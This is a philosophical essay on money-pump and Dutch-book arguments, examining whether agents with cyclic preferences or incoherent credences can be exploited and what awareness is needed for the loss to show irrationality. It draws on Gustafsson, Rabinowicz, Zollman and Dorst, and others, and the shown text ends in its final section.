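# Can agents with inconsistent preferences be exploited if they do not know they are inconsistent?

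## What are inconsistent preferences, and how does a money pump work?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should follow from its beliefs and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but also a firm or software such as a language model. One of the theory's best-known claims is that if an agent's preferences conflict with one another, a trader who learns of the conflict can propose a series of exchanges that the agent welcomes at each step, but that leave it with what it had at the start and less money. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump. The corresponding trick against a person's beliefs uses bets and is called a Dutch book.

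Philosophers use both devices to argue that the loss reveals a fault in the agent. But the victim in the usual examples seems not to notice what is happening, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from its preferences and how much from its ignorance. An agent that understood its own preferences, or the trader's plan, might avoid the loss. If so, the loss may not show that anything is wrong with the agent's preferences.

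### Preferences that run in a circle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, in which an agent prefers X to Y when it considers X better. Someone can prefer a broken arm to a broken leg and want neither. Some economists identify preference with choice, so that anyone who takes X when Y was available prefers X. According to the encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers think of a preference as a judgment that explains the choice.

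An agent has cyclic preferences when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, all at the same time. Somebody who picks A over B in the morning, B over C at noon and C over A in the evening may have changed her mind during the day. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) deals with this by treating a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, and particular choices as evidence for it. An observer who learns that the person changed her mind should withdraw the judgment that her preferences were cyclic.

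Preference cycles can arise from sensible-looking reasons. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar, to keep her intake down, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she likes sweet coffee. Someone committed to democracy who prefers whatever the majority prefers can also end up with a cycle. If a third of a group ranks the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds favour A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A.

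The first problem with such preferences arises even when no money is involved. If the coffee drinker is offered all three cups, she will prefer another to whichever one she takes. This was Davidson and colleagues' main objection. If a choice is rational only when the agent prefers no other option, cyclic preferences leave her no rational choice.

### The dean and the three contracts

In the standard illustration of a money pump, as Gustafsson tells it, a university dean can offer a job candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B, because the higher rank outweighs the small difference in salary, and B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in salary between them is large enough to outweigh the rank. She already has contract A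 when the dean starts offering to swap her contract for another, each time for a small bribe.

| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Why she agrees | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | Much better pay | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | Higher rank for slightly less pay | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | Higher rank for slightly less pay | $60 |

She is back at her first contract and $60 poorer, and the dean is already nodding towards contract C again.

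The story goes back to Davidson and colleagues, who credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their version, a "cynical department head" offers Mr. S. a series of exchanges for payments of $25, and the story ends as the department head proposes the third. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show an agent paying for something it could have kept for free; they may have wanted only to illustrate that Mr. S. would regret any choice he made. The term "money pump" came ten years later, in 1965.

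The pump works only if the bribe is small enough. Gustafsson calls one option a souring of another when the two are exactly alike except that the first is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about. Contract A less $20, written A⁻, is a souring of A. The candidate prefers A to A⁻, but she also prefers A⁻ to B, since $20 is too little to cancel the advantage in rank, and this lets the dean exploit her. In the simplest pump, the agent pays only for the last swap. It moves from A to C, from C to B, and from B to A⁻, when it could have kept A by doing nothing.

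Gustafsson argues that an agent cannot escape the pump by never paying, because a strict preference comes with some margin. If someone strictly prefers A to B, there should be some amount, perhaps tiny, that she would give up to get A. This is a substantive assumption, and it looks doubtful for an agent that cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as coins of the smallest denomination. For that case, he replaces the certain payment with a small chance of having to pay. The exploiter then collects only some of the time but still risks nothing. The payment does not have to be money. Someone who does not care about having more money can lose it freely without being irrational, so the exploiter must take something the agent values.

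Running a money pump repeatedly requires a stronger assumption than running it once. In the *Preferences* entry, a stamp collector pays 10 cents per swap and has lost 60 cents after two full cycles. The dealer can continue forever only if the collector is always willing to pay something for the next swap, however much she has already spent. Few real collectors would meet that condition for long. One cycle is enough for the philosophical argument, though, because the agent has then paid to get back what it already had.

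The standard pump also requires the candidate to be myopic, meaning that she weighs each offer as though it were the last decision she would ever make. An agent with foresight might turn down one of the trades.

### What the pump is supposed to prove

Economists and philosophers who use money pumps mostly want to defend expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational preference under uncertainty. According to this theory, one can assign each possible outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

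EU(X) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

The *Decision Theory* entry gives an example with holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and we assign Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

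No such numbers exist for an agent with cyclic preferences, because A's utility would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's.

Expected utility theory, at least for options with finitely many outcomes, follows from four axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A preference cycle violates this axiom. Independence requires, roughly, that improving one prize in a lottery and leaving the rest unchanged improves the lottery. Continuity requires, roughly, that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its chance is small enough. Preferences that satisfy all four axioms are called coherent.

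A money-pump argument for an axiom is meant to show that an agent who violates it, but is otherwise rational, would in some possible situation pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson offers such arguments for all four axioms and considers the first three compelling, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. His definition also requires that the agent knew in advance what decision problem it faced. The candidate in the dean's office does not know this, so Gustafsson finds the standard pump unconvincing as it stands.

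### The same trick with beliefs

Beliefs can conflict in a similar way. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A common assumption is that someone with credence 0.75 in an event will pay up to $0.75 for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) gives the example of an agent who, before a coin toss, has credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each outcome for $0.75, and each ticket pays $1 if it wins. Exactly one ticket wins, so she pays $1.50, collects $1, and loses $0.50 however the coin lands.

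The trick also works on someone whose credences sum to less than 1. If she has credence 0.4 in heads and 0.4 in tails, she would sell both tickets for $0.80 in total and then have to pay out $1. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit this way unless the two credences sum to exactly 1.

This is an instance of the Dutch book theorem: if betting odds break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees one side a loss. Conversely, if the odds obey those laws, no such set exists, given suitable limits on the bets allowed. Credences that obey the laws of probability are called probabilistically coherent, which is different from the coherence of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey in his essay "Truth and Probability".

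A Dutch book needs no sequence of trades, since the bookmaker can sell both tickets at once. Like the money pump, it relies on adding up transactions that are each acceptable alone. It assumes that an agent who would accept either bet will accept both. That assumption can fail. For example, a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. Defenders of the argument usually respond by supposing that the agent values each dollar equally and has no other immediate use for the money, or by stating the bets in units of utility.

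### Exploitable and exploited

An agent is exploitable if some possible series of offers would produce the loss, but it has been exploited only once the loss has occurred. Both arguments are about exploitability, so neither implies that anyone will go broke. The agent who assigns probability 0.75 to both heads and tails may never meet a bookmaker, or may refuse to bet. She could also profit if a confused or generous bookmaker bought the two tickets from her for $1.50, since she would then owe him only $1. Zollman and Dorst therefore describe the bookmaker as a fictional worst case for the agent's decisions.

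Suppose a household buys one basket of groceries for $11 when a second basket would have cost $8. Later, at different prices, it buys the second basket for $9 when the first would have cost $7. Each time it chose the more expensive basket, so its purchases rank each basket above the other. A trader could buy the unchosen basket each time, for $8 and $7, and sell the household the baskets it wanted for $11 and $9, making a profit of $5, a quarter of the $20 the household spent. The figures come from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026).

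Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, applied this calculation to two years of supermarket scanner records from 494 American households. They found conflicts of this kind, some involving longer cycles, in 396 households. The amount that could be extracted was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month. Because the number of possible cycles is extremely large, they averaged over short ones. Kader sampled cycles of every length and found nearly the same average, 6.07%, with individual households ranging from about 0.5% to 28%.

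The trader in these calculations is hypothetical. About four fifths of the households count as exploitable, but the studies record no one exploiting them. Some of these households may not be exploitable at all. Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were consistent and that errors in the recorded prices had produced the conflicts, although their test is biased towards not rejecting it.

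### What an agent might be aware of

The scanner records cover only prices and purchases, so we can't tell from them whether any of these shoppers had noticed a conflict. "Noticing" is also vague, because a shopper, a job candidate or a bettor could be unaware of different things.

The candidate may not know which trades or bets will be offered, or in what order. She learns that B is for sale only after she has paid for C. Because the dean knows his plan and she doesn't, her loss need not be a sign of irrationality.

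Or she may lack self-knowledge, because people can be wrong or unsure about what they prefer and how confident they are. Philosophers who write about credences call this self-knowledge introspection and define it strictly. An agent whose credence in something is 0.75 must be certain that it is 0.75. An agent can fall short of this and still have definite credences, which she would reveal in her bets.

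Knowing that one's attitudes are inconsistent takes more than knowing the attitudes themselves, since it requires comparing them and seeing that they conflict. For example, a person might be 90% confident of Fermat's Last Theorem because she has not heard that mathematicians proved it. She may know her exact credence, but she does not realize that it breaks the laws of probability, on versions that assign every necessary truth a probability of 1.

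Having one of these kinds of knowledge doesn't guarantee having the others. A candidate who had read the dean's full schedule of offers could foresee a $60 loss without working out that her preferences form a cycle. Another might have discovered the cycle in her preferences years ago and still not know that a dean plans to make her these offers.

The role of awareness therefore depends on the kind of awareness, and on whether we are explaining the loss or treating it as evidence against the agent's preferences. A myopic agent can lose without any of the three kinds, as long as it acts on its preferences or credences one offer at a time. For the loss to count against the preferences, Gustafsson requires the agent to know about the offers, but his definition does not mention the agent recognising its own inconsistency. The role of self-knowledge is less clear, because Zollman and Dorst hold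 that a sure loss must be one the agent could know about from its own perspective, and what it can foresee may depend on how well it knows its own mind.

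## What must the agent know for its loss to show that its preferences are irrational?

People who use the money pump often conflate two claims. The causal claim is that an agent that acts on cyclic preferences will lose money to a suitable series of offers. The normative claim is that this loss reveals a fault in the preferences. Someone can accept the causal claim and reject the normative one, and the two require different amounts of awareness from the agent.

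The causal claim requires no awareness, as the candidate in the dean's office illustrates, but it does require that attitudes reliably lead to the matching choices. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* has an example with 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which must be true. Someone has a credence of 1/1,001 in each, so her credences sum to less than 1 and she is open to a Dutch book. But if each credence has only a 99% chance of producing the corresponding bet, independently of the others, she will make all 1,000 bets less than once in 20,000 attempts. With the same reliability, the dean's three trades would all go through about 97% of the time.

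The normative claim, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to actually lose anything. To show that cyclic preferences are irrational, Gustafsson relies on the principle that if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. Whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. He can therefore set aside the objections that exploiters are rare, that the sums are small, and that a preference cycle might sometimes bring benefits. But his argument then depends heavily on the imagined situation, especially on what each party in it knows.

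### When is an exploitation fair?

Suppose a coin has landed heads, and the bookmaker has seen it but the agent hasn't. Her credence in heads is 0.5, so she sells him a ticket for $0.50 that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, and she loses $0.50. He was certain to win even though her credences were coherent. Zollman and Dorst use a case like this to explain why a Dutch book argument has to restrict what the bookmaker knows.

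The exploiter is usually allowed to know no more than the agent. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, justifies this restriction by the purpose of the argument, which is to show that the agent's attitudes work to its disadvantage by its own standards, given the information it has. If the exploiter is following a plan, the agent must therefore know the plan too. The dean's scheme does not meet this requirement, because the agent does not know the dean's plan.

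Equal knowledge isn't enough, because both parties could be ignorant. A dean might pull each contract out of a hat and happen to draw C, then B, then A. He would know no more than the candidate, and she would still lose $60 with no way to foresee it. Gustafsson's stricter condition rules this case out by requiring that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, including what the exploiter will offer if the agent refuses. On his account, an agent that knows all this and could keep what it has by refusing every offer is irrational if it follows a plan that leaves it with the same thing minus a payment.

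Zollman and Dorst propose that the agent and the bookmaker should have the same evidence, rather than the same knowledge. Suppose an agent has flipped a coin and is looking at the heads side, but hasn't updated her credence. She doesn't know that the coin landed heads, so a rule of equal knowledge would forbid the bookmaker to look at the coin. That seems too generous to her, since she has the evidence and isn't using it.

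They add that the two should also have the same limits on reasoning. Their example is a bookmaker who can solve NP-hard problems, which no known method solves quickly in all large cases. He could use their shared evidence to draw conclusions that the agent has no practical way to reach. His profit would show that he is better at computation, but it would show little about her rationality. So they count a loss as sure only if the agent could foresee it.

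### An agent that could work it out but has not

These conditions lead to different conclusions about an agent who has overlooked something simple. In the essay on "by their fruits" reasoning, Joachim is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He will buy a ticket for £50 that pays £100 if she is both, and sell one for £40 that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist. The two bets together lose him at least £10 whatever Sarah turns out to be. Suppose the bookmaker announces both bets beforehand, and Joachim knows both credences but has never compared them.

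Taken literally, a requirement of equal knowledge would excuse anyone who neglects to do a sum. It would make this exploitation unfair, because the bookmaker knows that the two bets lose money together and Joachim doesn't. Rabinowicz avoids the problem by assuming that the agent is logically and mathematically competent. A competent Joachim who considered the bets together would see that refusing both is better whatever happens, so he can lose only by deciding on each bet separately. Joachim also meets Gustafsson's requirement, since he knows what he will be offered. He meets Zollman and Dorst's if the comparison is within his abilities, which it surely is.

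So it seems enough that an agent is in a position to know of its inconsistency, at least when the missing step is easy. Difficult steps are harder to judge. Consider the person who is 90% confident of Fermat's Last Theorem. A bookmaker who can prove the theorem buys a ticket on it from her for $0.90 and collects $1. If the proof is beyond her, Zollman and Dorst's condition bars him from using it, so her loss doesn't show that she is irrational. There are many cases between hers and Joachim's. A cycle among three contracts is easy to spot, but one that runs through hundreds of options the agent has never compared side by side may not be. Zollman and Dorst would give the bookmaker any of the agent's limits that we don't want to condemn as irrational, so we have to decide which limits excuse an agent before we can apply their test.

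Zollman and Dorst raise a similar question about an agent who could discover her own credences by observing which bets she accepts. Observing her bets might be like using an external test, such as a brain scanner, or like taking an internal step such as modus ponens, which is inferring Q from P and "if P then Q". We can criticise someone's rationality for failing to draw an inference, but it is less clear that we can criticise it for not having had a scan. Joachim's oversight looks like a failure to draw an inference.

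Requiring only that the agent be in a position to know works less well for knowledge of the offers. Suppose the dean had left his schedule in the candidate's pigeonhole and she hadn't opened the envelope. She could have known which offers were coming, but she didn't pay knowingly, so Gustafsson's principle does not imply that she is irrational. She may have been careless in not opening the envelope, but that carelessness has nothing to do with her preferences.

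### Seeing the loss without being able to prevent it

Some philosophers doubt that a loss shows an agent's preferences to be irrational even when the agent has full knowledge. Levi (2002), in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, argues that money pumps fail to show that preferences should be acyclic. According to Rabinowicz, Levi accepts Dutch book arguments in which the bookmaker offers all the bets at once, because the agent could have refused them all and been better off whatever happened. In a money pump, the offers come one after another. At the first offer, the agent can only predict what it will do at the third, so it cannot choose at any single moment to refuse everything. It therefore never takes an option when a better one is available. Levi compares its payments to a tax on cyclic preferences and denies that being open to taxation is irrational.

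Rabinowicz replies by changing the example so that the agent could settle the whole sequence at the start but deals with each offer as it arrives. It then resembles someone who could consider a set of simultaneous bets together but takes them one by one. He thinks both kinds of argument support only the conditional conclusion that an agent had better not have cyclic preferences if it wants to be able to make its decisions separately and safely. He thinks transitivity has a strong claim to be a requirement of rationality, but not because of money pumps.

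Gustafsson grants that the first payment can be reasonable given the agent's preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves. The agent's cyclic preferences are the only reason it can't count on itself to refuse the later offers, so it pays now to avoid something worse that it would otherwise choose later. This answers Levi only if having to pay for such protection is itself a sign of irrational preferences, and Levi would say that it isn't.

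### Guaranteed losses without irrationality

Another challenge is that some losses don't seem to reveal a fault even though the agent can fully foresee them. Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, examined a Dutch book argument for Reflection, the principle that an agent's present credence in something should equal the credence it expects to have later. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, retells Christensen's counterexample, in which a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take LSQ tonight, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now that you will be able to fly.

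You would be right to ignore this advice, but a bookmaker can make you lose money if you do. Suppose your credence today that you can fly is 1%. He pays you $0.01 for a ticket worth $1 if you can fly, and tomorrow he sells you an identical ticket for $0.99. The tickets cancel out, so you have lost $0.98. Your credence today would still be reasonable even if you already knew every detail of his plan.

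Christensen argues that a Dutch book reveals a conflict among beliefs, and that a conflict between beliefs held at different times need not be a defect, just as a disagreement between two people need not be. Suppose one woman is 40% confident of rain and her neighbour is 60% confident. A bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from her for $0.40 and sell one to the neighbour for $0.60. Together they lose $0.20 whether or not it rains, but neither has to be irrational.

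Briggs thinks this goes too far, because a person who reasons and plans well should have earlier and later selves that fit together better than two strangers do. But she agrees that some guaranteed losses don't show irrationality, including some where all the bets are made at the same time. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and an agent is 20% confident that her own credences are incoherent because her credence in "A or B" is 0.25 higher than her credences in A and in B added together. She accepts a bet that pays her $0.20 if this suspicion is correct and costs her $0.05 if it isn't, which is fair given her 20% confidence. She also accepts bets on A, on B and on "A or B" that take effect only if the suspicion is correct, in which case they cost her $0.25 in total. She therefore loses $0.05 whether or not the suspicion is correct.

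Briggs calls this self-doubt, and she points out that an agent may have good evidence for it. She distinguishes it from incoherence by holding the agent's bets fixed and asking whether they would lose in every possible circumstance, including those in which the agent had different beliefs. Only an incoherent agent's bets would. *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that this test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. But if Briggs is right about the basic example, an agent can face a sure loss merely because it suspects itself of inconsistency, even when the suspicion is false.

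Christensen's objection does not apply directly to cyclic preferences. Gustafsson stipulates that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout the series of offers, so the agent has all three conflicting preferences at every step.

### The bookmaker as a dramatic device

Many defenders of Dutch book arguments deny that the loss is the point. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, follows Frank Ramsey and the philosopher Brian Skyrms in treating the bookmaker as a way to dramatise a conflict among the agent's own attitudes. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency", meaning that the agent values the same thing in two different ways at once. For example, the agent who paid $1.50 for tickets on both heads and tails was buying a guaranteed dollar, which she would presumably value at $1 if it were described that way.

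Ramsey complained that such a person's choices would depend on how someone presented the options. Cyclic preferences can have this effect even when no money changes hands. If a myopic candidate chooses between two of the dean's contracts, and then between the one she picked and the third, she ends up with whichever contract comes last.

On this reading, the agent's attitudes conflict whether or not it has noticed. Armendt still requires that the bookmaker have no information about the world that the agent lacks. This makes sense, because a loss caused by ignorance about the coin would illustrate only that ignorance. He also distinguishes a flaw in someone's judgments from a flaw in the person, who may be neither confused nor blameworthy. So awareness of the conflict could still affect how harshly we judge the agent.

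The monetary loss now no longer helps show that the agent is irrational. Armendt accepts this and holds that the norm against a divided mind is independent of the advice to pursue one's goals. But then the bookmaker example gives someone who rejects the norm no new reason to accept it. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, imagines beings that have beliefs but no preferences. They would have no interest in betting, yet something would be wrong with one that was more confident in P than in "P or Q". He suggests that credences justify regarding certain odds as fair, so if reasoning alone shows that a set of odds guarantees a loss, something is wrong with both the odds and the beliefs that justify them. He concedes that this is not a conclusive proof.

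I think idle money is a bigger problem for the argument about preferences than for the one about beliefs. Hardly anyone would defend Joachim's credences, but the coffee drinker has a reason for each of her preferences. She can say that she compares cups only in pairs and never values one cup in two ways. The argument can persuade her only if the loss itself counts as a reason against her preferences.

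In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz tries to use a loss to show that an agent's beliefs are irrational. He imagines a twin who shares an incoherent agent's credences, cares only about the money from whichever transaction is in front of her, and always maximises expected utility. A bookmaker offers her a Dutch book and she loses. If nothing is wrong with her desires or her way of choosing, the fault must lie in her credences, which the original agent shares. Schwarz is not entirely happy with the claim that the twin's choices are irrational, since she doesn't care about her total wealth. But if she did care about it, it would be unclear why she accepted every bet.

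*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* rejects both arguments. If falling in love caused a man to eat mud and leaves for a week, we would blame his response to love, not the love. Similarly, the fault might lie in how an agent acts on its attitudes. Adding that the agent ought to act on them does not help. If Joachim's credences are irrational, he ought to correct them first, and then he would no longer accept both bets. The argument's conclusion would therefore contradict its premise about how he should bet.

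A defender can avoid this last objection by arguing by contradiction, which doesn't require claiming that anyone should act on irrational preferences. Suppose cyclic preferences were rational. Then it would be rational to act on them, even when this means knowingly paying for something the agent could have kept for free. Since paying in that case is irrational, cyclic preferences can't be rational either. Gustafsson similarly argues that if an agent has to revise its cyclic preferences to escape the pump, the argument has succeeded.

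But the agent must act knowingly, so Gustafsson needs a series of offers that an agent with cyclic preferences would accept after reading the whole schedule. The dean's series doesn't meet this requirement, because a candidate who had read it and reasoned backwards from the last offer would stop after the first swap.

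## Does seeing the trades coming protect an agent with cyclic preferences?

Suppose an agent with cyclic preferences owns one unit of X. It would trade X for 0.95 as much Y, Y for 0.95 as much Z, and Z for 0.95 as much X. Making all three trades would leave it with 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, units of X. But an agent that knows its own preferences can calculate this before it starts. It sees that it would give up one unit of X for about 0.857 units of X, and it declines.

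The natural objection to money pumps is that an agent who sees the trades coming can refuse them. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick, who wrote in 1986 that a person who sees what is in store for him "need not act as if he wore blinders".

The agent in the example can avoid the loss, but it is too cautious because it assumes that the first trade commits it to the other two. If the trading stops as soon as it refuses, it can swap its X for 0.95 units of Y and stop there, because it sees that continuing would leave it with less X than it started with. It prefers 0.95 units of Y to its original unit of X, so trading once is better than not trading at all.

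### Working backwards from the last offer

The careful way to think about a known series of offers is backward induction, which means working out the last choice first, then each earlier choice in light of the later ones. Decision theorists call an agent sophisticated if it correctly predicts its later choices this way and takes them into account now.

In the simplest version of the dean's pump, the candidate pays only for the last swap. She has contract A, and she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The dean will offer her C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ (contract A less $20) for B. If she refuses any offer, he makes no more.

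At the third offer she would hold B, and she would accept A⁻ because she prefers it to B. At the second offer she would hold C. Accepting B would lead to A⁻, so she would be choosing between C and A⁻. She prefers C even to contract A without the payment, so she would refuse. At the first offer, she can therefore keep A or end up with C. She takes C, turns down the second offer, and pays nothing.

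If every swap costs $20, as in the dean's original plan, she pays $20 for C and stops. Rabinowicz also considers an agent that would rather complete the cycle, paying three times, than stop after one trade. This agent foresees that the first trade would lead to the other two, so it refuses to begin.

He shows that this protection holds however many options the cycle contains and however many rounds the trader plans. A sophisticated agent that accepts the first trade knows where it will end up. It could have refused and kept what it had, so it must prefer where it ends up to what it started with. Edward McClennen had argued in 1990 that sophisticated agents avoid being pumped, and Rabinowicz had agreed in 1995.

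But the protection comes from the rule that a refusal ends the trading, which lets the candidate keep whatever she has by saying no. The dean can make his offers under a different rule.

### A pump that catches the sophisticated agent

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, reverse the order of the offers and let an acceptance, instead of a refusal, end the trading. They call the result the Upfront Money Pump. In the dean's office it would go like this. The candidate has contract A, and the dean tells her his whole plan:

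1. She can pay him $20 now and keep contract A, and he will make no more offers.
2. If she refuses, he will offer her contract B for contract A. If she accepts, he will make no more offers.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer her contract C for contract A, and then he is finished.

The first offer looks absurd, since the dean is asking for $20 and giving her nothing she doesn't already have. But the offers look different to someone who works backwards from the last one.

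- **Third offer.** She would choose between A and C. She prefers C, so she would take it.
- **Second offer.** Refusing would lead to C, so she would really be choosing between B and C. She prefers B, so she would take it.
- **First offer.** Refusing would lead to B, so she is really choosing between A⁻ and B. She prefers A⁻, so she pays the $20.

She knows that she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but she also knows that she wouldn't refuse all three.

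*The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (Gustafsson, 2024) explains the same pump in one-syllable words. Gustafsson notes that philosophers were still relying on the foresight objection in 2020 and 2022.

The plan extends to cycles of any length. The trader first asks for a payment to leave the agent alone. If the agent refuses, the trader offers the second option in the cycle, then the third, and so on to the last, stopping as soon as the agent accepts. Backward induction again leads the agent to pay at the start.

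The payment can be enormous if we make the stronger assumption that the candidate's preferences never reverse over a difference of one cent, however much she would have to pay in total. The dean first offers to let her keep A for $1,000,000.02. If she refuses, he will offer her B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A again for $999,999.99, and so on down to C for one cent. She prefers each offer to the next one, even though it costs a cent more, so she accepts the first and the dean never has to make the remaining 100 million or so.

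Nobody on a salary of $5,000 has preferences like that, and the endless version of the stamp dealer's pump needed much the same assumption. But $20 is enough for the argument about rationality.

### Trusting yourself after a mistake

In the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz had found a different pump against sophisticated agents, in which the trader is persistent. The dean will make exactly three offers, and if the candidate refuses one, he repeats it next time. She ends up with A if she accepts no offers, C if she accepts one, B if she accepts two, and A⁻ if she accepts all three.

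In the last round she will accept whatever the dean offers, because she prefers it to what she holds and no more trades follow. In the second round she knows that she will make one more trade whether or not she accepts this one. Accepting moves her final contract one step further round the cycle, and she prefers each contract to the one before it, so she accepts. The same reasoning applies in the first round, where accepting leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to B. She prefers A⁻, so she makes all three trades. Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for any number of rounds, provided the payments never become large enough to reverse her preferences.

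This reasoning has a well-known problem. To decide about the first offer, the candidate has to predict what she would do after refusing it. But according to the argument, refusing it would be irrational. If she refused, she would therefore have evidence that she doesn't always choose rationally, and it isn't clear why she should expect to choose rationally from then on.

Gustafsson shows how this can stop the pump. Suppose the candidate expects that if she accepted C in the first round, she would foolishly cling to it and refuse everything else, but that if she refused C, she would choose sensibly and end up with B. Since she prefers B to C, she refuses, and the dean gets no money. Her expectations are consistent, because she expects to choose foolishly only after accepting, which is now the irrational move. To rule out such expectations, a defender of the pump has to say that rationality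 requires people to go on trusting themselves after they have made a mistake, which is hard to believe.

Rabinowicz knew of the problem and suggested that, in a short series of offers, an agent that started out confident in its own reasoning could dismiss a mistake as an isolated slip. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that this leaves out agents that started out less confident. Even a confident agent might find two slips in a row too much of a coincidence and conclude that it has some tendency to choose irrationally. Dougherty also says Rabinowicz overlooked that the agent could have evidence of a mistake before the last round. The remark Dougherty quotes is about the standard pump, where it is correct, but his worry about repeated offers doesn't depend on this criticism.

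*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) was an intermediate step. It describes another series of offers in which such an agent does worse than she could have. The candidate starts with A and could exchange it for B, then B for C, then C for A plus a bonus. Any refusal ends the trading. She would refuse the last exchange, since she prefers C to A even with the bonus, and by the same kind of reasoning she refuses the other two. So she keeps A when she could have had A plus the bonus. But no one has taken anything from her, and Rabinowicz still believed that exploiting a sophisticated agent required the contested kind of trust.

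The upfront pump showed that it doesn't. At every point in it, backward induction recommends a move that ends the trading, so the argument never has to describe what the candidate would do after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that she stays rational, and goes on trusting herself, as long as she has done nothing irrational. They then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose it is rational for her to refuse to pay the $20. Then she would arrive at the second offer with her rationality and her self-trust intact.
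2. Suppose it is also rational for her to refuse B. Then she would expect to choose rationally at the third offer and take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B was irrational after all. She would therefore take B.
3. In that case, refusing to pay the $20 leads to B. She prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing was irrational, which contradicts the first step.

Refusing to pay is therefore irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that paying can still be rational, so she need not be left without a rational option. Paying is rational if she expects to accept B after a refusal, and she may well expect that.

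### Who loses in which pump

A myopic candidate does well in the upfront pump. When asked for $20 to keep what she has, she sees only a choice between A and A⁻, and refuses. When offered B for A, she refuses again because she prefers A. When offered C for A, she accepts, and ends up with a contract she prefers to her first one without having paid for it.

The table shows what happens when each kind of agent faces each of the two series of offers. The results follow from the decision trees for the two pumps.

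| | Standard pump (C, then B, then A⁻) | Upfront pump (A⁻, then B, then C) |
|---|---|---|
| **Myopic agent** | Accepts all three offers and pays for A | Refuses twice, takes C, pays nothing |
| **Sophisticated agent** | Takes C, stops, pays nothing | Pays for A at the first offer |

Foresight therefore changes which offers are dangerous to an agent with cyclic preferences, but it doesn't make the agent safe. To exploit it, a trader needs to know how the agent reasons as well as what it prefers. If he uses the wrong money pump, he trades C for A and makes nothing.

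He also has to treat the two agents differently. The standard pump works on someone who doesn't look ahead, so the dean can keep his plan secret. The upfront pump works only if the candidate knows the plan and believes it, because otherwise she has no reason to pay him $20.

Rabinowicz's persistent dean, who repeats any offer that is refused, would exploit both the myopic candidate and the sophisticated one, if the sophisticated one keeps trusting herself. His persistence makes no difference to the myopic candidate, because she never refuses an offer.

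Planning ahead without predicting one's own behaviour protects an agent in some money pumps but not others. A naive agent picks the best available plan without considering that she might later abandon it. If her preferences are cyclic, there may be no best plan, because for every outcome there is another she prefers. Gustafsson therefore considers a rule that excludes an option only if some alternative is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. This rule excludes A⁻, because the candidate prefers A to both A⁻ and B, but it leaves A, B and C. So in the standard pump, a naive candidate may set out to get B. Once she has B, she can no longer keep A for free, so the rule no longer excludes A⁻, and she pays for it. In the upfront pump, she follows the same rule and refuses the $20 payment, so she loses no money.

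### What the sophisticated agent has to know

To use backward induction, the candidate must know which offers are coming and in what order. She must also know her own preferences, including the ones she would act on later, and expect to act on them.

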